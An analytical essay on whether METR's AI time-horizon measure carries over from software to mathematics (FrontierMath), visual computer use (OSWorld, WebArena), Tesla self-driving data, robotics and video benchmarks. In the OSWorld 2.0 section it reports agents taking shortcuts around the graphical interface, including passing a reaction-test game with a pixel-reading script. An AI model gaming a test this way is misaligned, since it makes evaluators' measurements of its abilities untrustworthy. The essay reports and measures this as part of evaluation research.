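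Benchmark design may also explain some of the agreement. A useful test has questions that people can finish in a reasonable time and that current models sometimes get wrong. If those questions take people between a few minutes and a few hours, a model with a middling score will have a horizon in that range. Benchmark design can't explain everything, though, since METR applied similar methods to visual computer use and got horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

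Even mathematics is broader than these tests. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* lists several important activities that it could not measure, including making interesting conjectures and generalising existing results. Contest questions are already well posed and have known answers, so they leave out much of a mathematician's work.

METR's inference therefore holds for text-based, self-contained tasks with checkable answers. Developers can also train models directly on such answers, which is a reason for models to improve in these domains together. To learn whether the software trend applies to other kinds of tasks, researchers need benchmarks that lack some of these features.

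### Mathematics after 2025

Contest mathematics soon stopped being useful for comparing the best models. Epoch AI combined two sets of expert difficulty ratings to place contest problems on one scale, and found that public models solved more than 95% of problems rated up to 5. GPT-5 solved more than 67% of those rated 6 to 7. Such ratings rank problems by difficulty but don't give a time in minutes, so they can't replace human times in the horizon formula.

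*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a harder set of hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. Epoch AI later added Tier 4, a separate set of about 50 especially difficult problems. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of them in a single run, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

Scores then rose quickly. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems used, but GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55% on the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25% on the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that access raised the score.

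In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 338 problems, of which 295 are in Tiers 1–3, so Tier 4 has 43. In September, OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model scored 98% on Tier 4, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated the same month. The corrections mean that earlier scores are not strictly comparable with this one, but errors in the old problems are unlikely to account for most of the rise from 13% to 98%.

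These scores are not time horizons, and nobody appears to have published a mathematics horizon since 2025 for frontier models using their full reasoning. METR's tracker mainly covers software, machine learning and security. Liu and colleagues convert no mathematics benchmarks to human time.

Ryan Greenblatt has measured how models perform on mathematics when they must answer without written reasoning, which indicates how much they can work out internally before they start to write. Current models do much better on hard mathematics when they can write out and check long arguments, so a time horizon measured without written reasoning can't substitute for the missing one measured with it.

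Epoch AI's capabilities index combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, and Epoch AI also computes separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports that the logarithm of METR's horizon tracked the general index closely until METR's measure saturated. Using that relationship to convert a mathematics score into a time horizon would assume that equally difficult mathematics and software tasks take people equally long, because the minutes would come from software tasks.

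The separate indices show that results in mathematics and software engineering can diverge. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports a record score of 170 in mathematics for GPT-6 Astra and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. In most generations, Anthropic's models have done better on software than on mathematics, relative to their overall scores. Different companies' models may therefore set the frontier trends in mathematics and software.

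### Human times for FrontierMath

To calculate a FrontierMath horizon, researchers would need to know how long the problems take people, but the published descriptions are broad. Epoch AI says a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours and the hardest take several days. For Tier 4 alone, it says problems can take experts weeks.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT that is the closest thing to a measured baseline. About 40 strong mathematics students and subject experts formed eight teams, and each team had internet access and 4.5 hours to work on 23 problems. The teams solved 19% of the problems on average, while OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. Every problem that o4-mini solved was also solved by at least one human team.

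Dividing total working time by the number of solved problems gives four to five person-hours per success. This includes time that teams spent on problems they failed to solve, much as METR's adjustment does. Participants who answered a survey afterwards reported spending an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. The two figures measure different things, and neither gives a time for a particular problem.

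The human success rate is also uncertain, partly because no team had experts in all four advanced subjects. If a problem counts as solved when any team solved it, the human score rises from 19% to about 35%, but then people get eight attempts and the model gets one. Epoch AI also reweighted the results to match the mix of difficulty in the full benchmark, which raised the two human scores to about 30% and 52%. The same reweighting gave o4-mini about 37%, but its actual score on the full benchmark was 19%, so Epoch AI doubted the adjustment was sound.

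GPT-5.4 Pro's scores also raise doubt about whether human time would predict difficulty well enough. If a typical problem in Tiers 1–3 takes an expert 5 hours and a typical Tier 4 problem takes 80 hours, the model's score falls from 50% to 38% over four doublings of human time. That implies a slope of about 0.12, well below METR's cut-off of 0.25. Tier 4 has only 48 problems, so the true success rate could be well below 38%, but even 25% would imply a slope of just 0.27. Either Tier 4 problems take people much less time than this example assumes, or human time is a poor guide to how hard research-level mathematics problems are for models.

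### Why a score near 100% gives no horizon

Locating the 50% point requires a reasonable number of failures. GPT-6 Astra's score of 98% on a set of 43 problems means that it failed one. If every problem takes an expert 40 hours, the horizon depends almost entirely on that failure and the assumed slope.

| Problems solved out of 43 | Horizon at β = 0.6 | Horizon at β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | About 1,300 hours | About 230 hours |
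| 42 | About 3,000 hours | About 350 hours |
| 43 | Infinite | Infinite |

With 42 of 43 answers correct, the formula gives a horizon of about two working months at the steeper slope and about a year and a half at the shallower one. At a slope of 0.12, as in the GPT-5.4 Pro example, it gives more than ten million working years. With all 43 correct, raising the horizon always improves the fit, so no finite value is best. Real problems differ in length, but the horizon would still be hard to estimate because there would be almost no failures to work from.

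A near-perfect score shows at most that the horizon is probably longer than most of the tasks. Even this lower bound requires reliable data on how long the tasks take humans, which FrontierMath lacks. Calculating a doubling time requires horizons from at least two dates, so the three-month figure for Mock AIME can't be extended to 2026 either.

In September 2026, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that it says consists of 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August. A model has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, in a formal language that lets a computer check the proof. Such a benchmark can show further progress where older tests are no longer difficult enough.

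Unsolved mathematics problems can't be used to measure a time horizon, because no one has ever completed them. The decades since a problem was posed don't show how long people have worked on it, since many people may have tried it, or hardly anyone. METR's rule of dividing human time by the human success rate would require dividing by zero. If a model solves one of these problems, mathematicians can judge how important the result is, but they have no successful human attempt to time.

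## Results for visual computer use, and what happened after 2025

Unlike the programming, mathematics and science benchmarks, visual computer-use benchmarks require an agent to look for information that isn't in the question, and each action changes what the agent sees next. METR's 2025 comparison found far shorter horizons on the two benchmarks of this kind that it included, OSWorld and WebArena.

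### How the agents see and act

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 everyday tasks for a computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. One task is to remove the subtitles from a video and save them as a separate file, and another is to centre a document's title. In the most humanlike setting, the agent receives a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels and replies with a line of code, such as `click(300, 540)` to click the mouse at that point. It then gets a new screenshot and chooses its next action, for up to 15 steps in the original tests. A script written for that task then checks the result. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the agent passes them by reporting that they can't be done.

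*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on 812 tasks in working copies of websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting service. For example, an agent may have to search the shop's order history to find when the user last bought shampoo. In the original tests, agents received each page as a text outline, called an accessibility tree, with a number for every button and link, and saw no images. To press an "Add to Cart" button numbered 1582, an agent writes `click [1582]`, so it doesn't have to locate the button on the screen.

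In the first results, the best agent completed 12% of OSWorld tasks, while people completed 72%. On WebArena, the best agent completed 14% of tasks and people completed 78%.

### The 2025 estimate

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found that computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. In March 2025 the gap was about 50-fold, with horizons of one to two hours for software and a minute or two for computer use. Computer-use horizons grew at a similar rate but were about two years behind, which is roughly how long a 50-fold increase takes if horizons double every four months.

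The evidence for these figures was thin. METR had no results for individual tasks on either benchmark, so it assumed a slope of 0.6 and estimated the figures from overall scores. Its list of further experiments began with getting those results and checking whether longer tasks are harder for agents.

Xie and colleagues' results weakly suggest that the true slope was lower. They split the scores of one agent, based on GPT-4V, by how long people took on the tasks. It solved 17% of tasks that took people under a minute, 13% of those that took one to three minutes, and 5% of longer ones. If typical tasks in the three groups take 35 seconds, 1 minute 44 seconds and 6 minutes, the slope is about 0.4. But this estimate comes from one weak agent, and the typical times are guesses.

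The human times were also rough. For OSWorld, METR used a chart and a summary table from the original study, in which computer science students attempted tasks in software they hadn't used before. Regular users would probably be faster. For WebArena, METR used recordings of people doing the tasks, but published human times for WebArena differ widely. Zhou and colleagues report an average of 110 seconds and a success rate of 78%, while Xie and colleagues, who tested people on 100 of the same tasks, report a median of 35 seconds and a success rate of 88%. A few slow tasks raise an average more than a median, which may explain part of the difference in times.

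Errors of this size are too small to explain a 40-fold gap. The growth rate and the two-year lag are less certain because they depend more on the assumed slope.

### Were misplaced clicks the cause?

METR suggested that poor tools might explain the gap. Xie and colleagues had examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The agents often described the right plan in their code comments and then clicked in the wrong place.

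METR acknowledged that this might not explain the WebArena results, since agents there could select a button by its number. Many of the failures were unrelated to aiming clicks. Zhou and colleagues told the agents to stop if a task seemed impossible, and GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Without that instruction, its score rose from 11.7% to 14.4%, still far below the human score.

The OSWorld results also suggest that more accurate clicking would not have been enough to match human performance. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 a text list of everything on the screen, with coordinates, instead of a screenshot. It scored 12.2%, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4V using screenshots alone. Supplying the coordinates may have doubled the score, but people still scored 60 percentage points higher. The 75% figure also includes every failed attempt with a bad click, and some of those attempts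 would have failed anyway.

### Scores since 2025

In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its Computer-Using Agent, which works from screenshots, scored about 38% on OSWorld and 58% on WebArena. *Where's my ten minute AGI* reported that UI-TARS-1.5 led OSWorld with 42.5% by May, and predicted that the best score would exceed 85% by the end of the year.

XLANG Lab, the research group that maintains OSWorld, then fixed more than 300 problems in the benchmark, including ambiguous instructions, websites that had changed and unreliable scoring. The lab's project page, *OSWorld*, dates the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, to 28 July 2025. The lab tells developers to compare new results only with others from that version.

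AIgazine's *The Race to Human-Level Computer Use* reports a score of about 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by October 2025. *OSWorld 2.0* puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.5% in June 2026. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official rankings updated on 7 August 2026, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent system, which adds other software to a model, at 90.2%.

| Date | Model or agent | Score | Version |
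|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4, with a text list of the screen | 12.2% | Original |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | About 38% | Original |
| May 2025 | UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5% | Original |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 61% | Verified |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | Verified |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Verified |

Models therefore passed the human score of 72.36% between October 2025 and June 2026. The forecast of 85% by the end of 2025 was right that scores would rise, but it was at least several months too early.

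The human score probably understates what people can do, so an agent that passes it may still do worse than a skilled user. The students scored 85% on tasks that took under a minute but only 50% on those that took over three minutes, and someone who uses the software every day would probably do better. The students also attempted the tasks before XLANG Lab repaired them, so they may have lost points to ambiguous instructions that later agents didn't face.

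Epoch AI's review of the OSWorld benchmark found that most tasks need fewer than ten steps and that success often depends on interpreting an ambiguous request. Epoch AI concludes that a near-perfect score would mean a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux. XLANG Lab, which created the benchmark, attributes the leading models' success mainly to training on large amounts of recorded human computer use.

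Epoch AI also found that many OSWorld tasks don't require a graphical interface. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, the agent was told to trim a video with GIMP, an image editor, but it typed a command for a different program. When agents can take such shortcuts, becoming better at programming raises their OSWorld scores even if they are no better at using a screen.

*WebATLAS* (2025) claims that many WebArena tasks are impossible, citing the 78% human success rate, and uses a checked subset of 165 tasks. The human score is weak evidence for this claim, because Zhou and colleagues traced half of the human failures to misread requests, incomplete answers and unfinished work, which don't show that a task is impossible.

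### Testing the equal-growth forecast

If computer-use horizons grow at the same rate as software horizons, the 50-fold gap will remain, and computer use will reach each software milestone about two years later. METR expected that even domains with horizons of seconds to minutes might reach days to weeks within five years. But it had studied very few domains with short horizons, and it said it didn't know whether they would catch up or stagnate.

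METR's method for overall scores can turn the later OSWorld results into rough horizons. The table below uses the same typical times as before for the three task groups, lengthened to account for human failures, as METR did.

| OSWorld score | Horizon at β = 0.4 | Horizon at β = 0.6 | Horizon at β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.5% (May 2025) | 1.5 min | 1.7 min | 1.9 min |
| 61% (October 2025) | 5.8 min | 4.6 min | 3.8 min |
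| 86% (August 2026) | 70 min | 26 min | 11 min |
| Doubling time, May 2025 to August 2026 | 2.7 months | 3.8 months | 5.9 months |

With METR's slope of 0.6, the horizon doubled about every four months, close to the recent software rate. Doubling every four months from May 2025 would have given a score of about 84% in August 2026, and the actual score was 86%. Doubling every seven months, the long-run software rate, would have given 69%.

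Equal growth therefore fits the OSWorld scores, but many other growth rates would have fitted about as well, because the same four-month doubling predicts 75% with a slope of 0.4 and 96% with a slope of 1.2. The calculation also treats the original and repaired benchmarks as one test. By 2026, agents were solving so many of these short tasks that their horizon could no longer be estimated from OSWorld.

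### Longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a harder benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues), in June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original OSWorld tasks. About 70% take more than an hour, and the longest take around six hours.

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim for a conference trip. It reads the reimbursement policy, finds receipts in an email inbox, checks them against bank charges, and looks up the traveller's employee number in an old report. One agent took 493 steps across five applications and submitted the claim, but it made small mistakes with the daily allowances and left some images out of the attachments. It received a partial score of 0.76 but failed under the stricter rule, which requires every check to pass.

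At launch, the benchmark's best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8%. The two measures can rank agents differently. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that its largest model fully completed 21.2% of tasks, slightly more than Opus 4.8, but had a lower partial score of 53.3%.

OpenAI later reported a score of 72.6%, but this figure includes partial credit, so it can't be compared with the 20.6%. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scores 54.8%. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has since scored 77.67% with partial credit on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, and it fully completes 44.33% of the tasks. Only full completion counts as a success when estimating a time horizon.

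*OSWorld 2.0* also breaks down full completion by estimated human time, which METR lacked for the original OSWorld:

| Human time | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 min | 20% | 24% |
| 45 to 90 min | 19% | 19% |
| 90 to 137 min | 17% | 17% |
| 137 to 163 min | 5% | 5% |
| 163 to 360 min | 0% | 0% |

Neither model completes half of the shortest tasks, so their horizons lie below most of the benchmark's range. If typical tasks in the five groups take 20, 65, 110, 150 and 240 minutes, a curve fitted to GPT-5.5's results has a slope of about 0.5 and reaches 50% at around five minutes. This five-minute estimate is a long extrapolation based on about 15 successes.

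Opus 5's score of 44.33% gives a better estimate because the model succeeds on nearly half the tasks. With the same typical times, its horizon is about an hour. Changing the slope from 0.3 to 1.2 moves the estimate only from about 45 to 70 minutes.

### What a computer-use horizon measures in 2026

*OSWorld 2.0* argues that the link between human time and agent success is weaker for visual computer use than for software. Of the tasks that people could do in under 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for agents, and 44% were hard. In one hotel-booking task, an advertisement keeps moving around the screen. A person closes it easily, but the agent clicks where the close button was in its last screenshot, after the button has moved. However, the paper's comparison of human time and agent success uses partial scores averaged over five models of very different ability. For full completion by GPT-5.5,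 the estimated slope relating success to human time is close to the software figure.

The leading models now miss the user's requirements more often than they misplace clicks. GPT-5.5 labelled the problems in each attempt, and people verified the labels. GPT-5.5 had trouble reading or locating things on the screen in 22 of its 108 attempts, and Opus 4.7 did in 50 of its own. In more than 90 attempts by each model, the final result was plausible or partly complete but did not match what the user had asked for. Agents forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked the user. Allowing more steps didn't help GPT-5.5, which scored about 14% whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps.

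The reviewers also flagged a possible mismatch between the agent's work and the automatic scoring in about 40% of each model's attempts. If the scoring marked some correct work as failure, the true horizons are longer than these estimates.

Agents also still avoid the graphical interface when they can. GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code, files or direct access to an application's data in 71% of the tasks. It passed a browser game meant to test quick reactions with a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent a command line alongside the mouse and keyboard, whereas most of the official baselines rely on the graphical interface. A horizon from OSWorld 2.0 therefore partly measures programming ability, and a horizon for purely visual work could be shorter.

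### Has the gap closed?

On tasks that take a few minutes, models have caught up with the people who took the original OSWorld test. On longer tasks they still fail more often than they succeed, and their horizons are still much shorter than on software. METR puts Claude Mythos Preview's horizon on software at no less than 16 hours, compared with one hour for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0.

The gap may therefore have narrowed from 50-fold. But if the best software horizon in July 2026 was really 50 hours, the gap was as wide as in 2025. METR's suite can't show which is true.

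The lag is easier to estimate because it depends on when software horizons passed one hour, which METR could measure well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour on software in February 2025, about 17 months before Opus 5 did on OSWorld 2.0. That would be a shorter lag than the two years METR estimated. But the OSWorld 2.0 times are annotators' estimates. If they are twice the true times, Opus 5's horizon is half an hour. Anthropic's models reached that on software in October 2024, so the lag would be 21 months.

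## Driving, robots and video, and where human time stops predicting difficulty

In 2025, computer-use horizons were far shorter than software horizons but grew about as fast. Driving horizons grew the slowest of any domain in METR's comparison. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software drives the car while the owner watches the road, ready to take over. METR found that FSD's horizon doubled about every 20 months.

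### Turning miles into a time horizon

METR took its driving data from a website that pools surveys and reports from two tracking apps. Tesla owners record each disengagement, in which the driver has to take over by steering, braking or pressing the accelerator. Under the FSD Community Tracker's definitions, a disengagement is critical if it was needed for safety, for example because the car was about to run a red light, and non-critical if the car was in the wrong lane.

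In METR's calculation, an hour of driving without a disengagement counts as success at an hour-long task. The owners' reports give only average distances between failures, so METR assumed that a failure is equally likely in every minute of driving. If m is the mean time between failures, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is

```
p = e^(−t/m)
```

Setting p to one half gives t = m · ln 2, or about 0.69m. A car that averages 60 minutes between failures therefore has a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes. The horizon is shorter than the average because a few very long runs pull the average up.

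To convert miles into minutes, METR assumed speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways, and gave city and highway miles equal weight. The overall average is 40 mph because the car spends twice as long on the city half. Fortune (2025) reported that the owners' data showed a critical disengagement about every 340 miles in July 2025. At 40 mph, that is one every 8.5 hours, which gives a 50% horizon of 5.9 hours. METR's own horizons may be shorter because its description refers to disengagements in general, not just critical ones.

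A driverless car that finishes only half its trips safely is not usable, so the 50% horizon is a poor measure of usefulness here. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of m · ln(1/0.99), or about 1% of the mean time between failures. For the 340-mile figure, the 99% horizon is five minutes.

The assumption of a constant failure rate also matters. Suppose a car fails every 30 minutes in city centres and never on highways, and spends equal time on each. It averages 60 minutes between failures, but it has no 50% horizon, because half its trips are on highways and succeed at any length. METR's adjustment for city and highway miles makes software versions easier to compare, but it doesn't solve this problem.

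### Why the driving trend was slow

At METR's estimate of 0.6 doublings a year, the horizon grows by about 50% a year, or eightfold in five years. With software's seven-month doubling time, it would grow almost 400-fold in the same period.

Some of the difference may come from the data. METR acknowledged that owners may use FSD only where they expect it to work well. It considered the lack of data from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, a bigger problem. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but it doesn't publish the data METR would need, and METR wasn't sure how to interpret the claim. If 2,000 miles between interventions meant the same for Waymo as for Tesla, it would correspond to a horizon of about 35 hours, several times what Tesla owners were reporting eight years later. The 20-month doubling time therefore applies to Tesla's product rather than to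 the best driving system available.

Still, driving is the only domain in the comparison whose data come from real use. A critic of METR's chart, replying to a reader in Transformer, objected that the other benchmarks don't independently confirm the software trend, because annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are often unrealistic, and AI developers train their models heavily on tasks of these kinds. The first two complaints don't apply to cars on public roads, where the human time is the length of the drive. The most realistic data gave the slowest trend, which is some reason to think benchmarks exaggerate growth. But this is only one case, and FSD is a specialised driving system, whereas most of the other trends track general-purpose language models.

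### Driving data since 2025

Newer figures vary too much to extend METR's trend. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, put version 13 of FSD at about 400 miles between critical disengagements and expected 800 to 1,200 from version 14. Roth's *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* reports that, in the owners' data, the distance then appeared to rise 20-fold with version 14.1, fell back almost to the level of version 13 with version 14.2, and stayed low through version 14.3.

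A 20-fold rise is 4.3 doublings, or about seven years of progress at METR's rate. METR's frontier rule would keep version 14.1 and drop the versions after it, so the chart would show a lasting gain even if the spike was due to chance.

Such spikes become more likely as a system improves, because there are fewer failures to count. Suppose owners drive 8,000 miles with a new version and record two critical disengagements. The average is 4,000 miles per disengagement, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,100 to 33,000.

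A later Electrek article cites data suggesting that version 14 can travel a couple of thousand miles between critical interventions. *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles*, a blog post by the car-accessory seller Basenor, reports that Tesla claimed more than 25,000 miles between driver interventions in August 2026. The table converts these distances into horizons using METR's formula and a speed of 40 mph.

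| Source of the figure | Miles between failures | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' data, July 2025 (Fortune) | 340 | 5.9 hours |
| Version 13 (Electrek) | About 400 | 6.9 hours |
| Version 14 (Electrek) | About 2,000 | 35 hours |
| Tesla's claim, August 2026 (Basenor) | Over 25,000 | Over 430 hours |

If the distance had grown from 340 miles at METR's rate, it would have reached about 530 miles by August 2026. Version 14.3 fell short of that if it was close to version 13, and Tesla's claim is almost 50 times higher. The sources also count different events, so the rows don't form a trend.

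Tesla's software now gives drivers a new reason not to intervene by displaying a streak, the distance they have covered without taking over while FSD is active. InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* describes a video from the record-holding driver in which the car hits a large pothole and passes a do-not-enter sign to reach its parking space. Some drivers have found ways to stop the car without ending the streak, such as unbuckling their seat belt or pressing the park button. Longer distances between interventions may therefore partly reflect more tolerant drivers.

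Collisions are harder to hide, but they measure the car and its supervising driver together. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports Tesla's own figures of 1,579 serious collisions in 9.48 billion miles with FSD engaged, or one every 6 million miles. Drivers prevented an unknown number of others, so these figures can't provide a horizon for the car alone.

### Robot arms

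METR also included RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. It took scores for 18 tasks from a public leaderboard and used the length of each task's demonstration as the human time. METR does not discuss a horizon or doubling time for robots in its written findings. As with OSWorld, METR still wanted separate results for each task. Until someone checks whether longer tasks are harder, an RLBench horizon depends on a slope taken from software tasks.

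There are reasons to doubt that the slope carries over. Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that people very quickly do some spatial reasoning and intuitive physics that AI systems can't do, while rote mathematics takes people a very long time and machines very little. Much physical work is also quick for people but hard for machines. Picking up a wet glass takes a person about as long as clicking a button, so human time doesn't show which is harder for a machine. Nguyen and Fithian think robotics badly needs a scale the public can understand, but they warn that human time may not be the best one.

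### Longer videos are barely harder

Video benchmarks failed METR's test of validity, which requires a slope (β) of at least 0.25.

Video-MME consists of multiple-choice questions about videos up to an hour long, and METR used the length of the video as the human time. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical videos in the two groups last 1 minute and 42 minutes, the slope is about 0.15. METR calculated that the model's accuracy would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, almost 17 times as long as the longest video in the test.

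At such a low slope, a small improvement in accuracy makes the horizon much longer. Raising accuracy from 67% to 80% doubles a model's odds of success, which roughly doubles its horizon at β = 0.6 but multiplies it by 25 at β = 0.15. A chart of video horizons would therefore show rapid growth even if accuracy had risen only that much.

Other video benchmarks show the same weak relationship. On LVBench, length barely affects success. LongVideoBench has videos from 8 seconds to an hour long, and GPT-4o scores only 10% lower on the longest group than on the shortest. Models usually do worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds.

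Irrelevant footage in long videos doesn't explain the weak relationship between video length and difficulty. METR tested this explanation by running GPT-4o-mini on all 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, whose creators marked the segments a viewer needs to answer each question. Each doubling in the length of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. By comparison, with a slope of 0.6 and ignoring guesses, a model with a success rate near 50% would lose about 15 points per doubling.

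METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the length of the video. To say what colour hat a speaker wore, a person has to find one moment, whether the recording lasts a minute or an hour. People can also skip ahead, so the length of a video is a poor measure of human time. METR couldn't find data on how long people actually take, and those times might predict difficulty better. The video results therefore don't show that human time itself fails to predict difficulty.

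### Prices, exam questions and contest problems

METR found a similar problem with price in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs that records what the client paid for each. The success of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly correlated with a job's price. This surprised METR, because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as its own software tasks, where length predicts difficulty well. METR offered no explanation, but a price may depend on how urgently the client wants the work, which doesn't make the work harder. Instead of a "task value horizon", the price of jobs that a model completes half the time, METR recommends reporting how much money the model would have earned or its percentage score.

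On GPQA Diamond, the slope depends on the model. Questions that took experts longer were clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo but hardly harder for Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR said that label noise, meaning wrong answers in the key, might explain a similarly low slope for o3-mini. If the key is wrong for 10% of questions regardless of their length, a model that answers every question correctly would score 90% on short and long questions alike.

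A benchmark can therefore pass METR's validity test for weak models but fail it for strong ones. Assuming a slope of 0.6 hides this change. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the problem extends beyond video and saturated exams, citing the labour-market results in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*.

The slope can also be suspiciously high. METR rated easy, medium and hard problems on LiveCodeBench at 8, 20 and 40 minutes, which gives a slope of about 1.4. To match the slope of METR's software tasks, the hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as the easy ones, instead of five times. METR concluded that hard contest problems are harder in ways other than length, such as needing a cleverer idea.

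The slope affects how much a model's horizon grows as the model improves. With a slope of 1.4, doubling the odds of success lengthens the horizon by only about 40%. When METR assumed a slope of 0.6 for LiveCodeBench, o4-mini appeared to have a much longer horizon than earlier models, but with the actual slope its horizon was only somewhat longer. Two domains can therefore have different doubling times simply because human time predicts difficulty better in one of them.

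### When each extra minute is another chance to fail

Ord proposed an explanation of why length should matter at all. He assumed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task, as METR assumed for driving. The chance of success is then

```
p = 2^(−t/h)
```

where t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, except that the clock runs in human working time.

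The formula follows if a long task is a chain of subtasks and failing any of them fails the whole task. Doubling the length then squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The number of subtasks doesn't matter as long as the failure rate per minute stays the same.

The table compares this formula with METR's logistic curve for a model with a one-hour horizon.

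| Human time | METR's curve (β = 0.6) | Ord's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 90% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

The two curves agree fairly well below an hour and diverge above it. Ord judged by eye that his curve fits Kwa and colleagues' data about as well as theirs, with one adjustable number instead of two, but he didn't test this statistically. In his model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. If horizons double every seven months, models would reach any given task length at 99% reliability about four years after first reaching it at 50%.

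Kwa and colleagues found a four- to sixfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, which is larger than Ord's model predicts. This counts only somewhat against his model. METR cautions that its 80% horizons aren't fully independent of its 50% horizons, because both come from the same simple curve. Better results on tasks that an AI model rarely solves can even lower its 80% horizon. Variation among tasks would also widen the gap. As Ord notes, if some tasks carry more risk per minute than others, the average success rate falls more slowly at long lengths than his formula predicts.

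Repeated attempts suggest that a model's success depends heavily on the particular task, beyond how long the task takes people. If failure were purely random, a model attempting a task at its horizon eight times would get the same result every time in fewer than 1% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that, across METR's whole suite, independent attempts would all give the same result for about 60% of model-task pairs. The actual share was 83%. A constant failure rate may therefore describe how average success declines with task length, but not what happens when a model retries the same task.

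Human results fit the constant-failure-rate model less well. Kwa and colleagues' contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Under the model, the success rate is squared each time task length doubles, which gives 6% at six hours and 0.4% at 12 hours, but the actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% for 12 hours, which is the value for six.) People may be better than AI agents at noticing and repairing earlier mistakes. But the human data also mix people of different ability, which would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant failure rate.

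Ord says it is unknown whether his model applies outside METR's tasks, but it does help explain the results in other domains. A longer drive has more junctions and lane changes, so there are more chances to fail. Debugging a complicated system is similar. But a question about a single scene in a video takes no more steps to answer when the video is half an hour longer. Length predicts difficulty when longer tasks have more steps that must all go right, and a domain's slope roughly indicates whether they do.

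### A flat stretch in the software scale

Even on METR's own tasks, the relationship between human time and difficulty is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, replacing METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve estimated from the models' successes and failures. The curve was flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that took people longer within that range were little or no harder for the models. Outside that range, the curve was close to a straight line.

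They tested the curve by fitting it to about four fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. Both versions of their method predicted better than METR's shared-slope method on all 12 of their measures. Much of the improvement came from models, mostly from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons are 2 to 15 minutes under METR's method. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

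When a model's horizon rises from 4 to 15 minutes, its chance of success hardly changes at any task length, although the rise is almost two doublings on METR's chart. Equal distances on the chart therefore don't represent equal amounts of progress.

The 50-fold gap between computer use and software in March 2025 spans 5.6 doublings, and 3.9 of them lie between 2 and 30 minutes. If difficulty is also flat over that range for screen tasks, most of the gap represented little difference in ability, and computer-use agents could cross it quickly. Otherwise, the gap was a real obstacle. Nguyen and Fithian studied only software tasks, so we can't tell from their result which is true.

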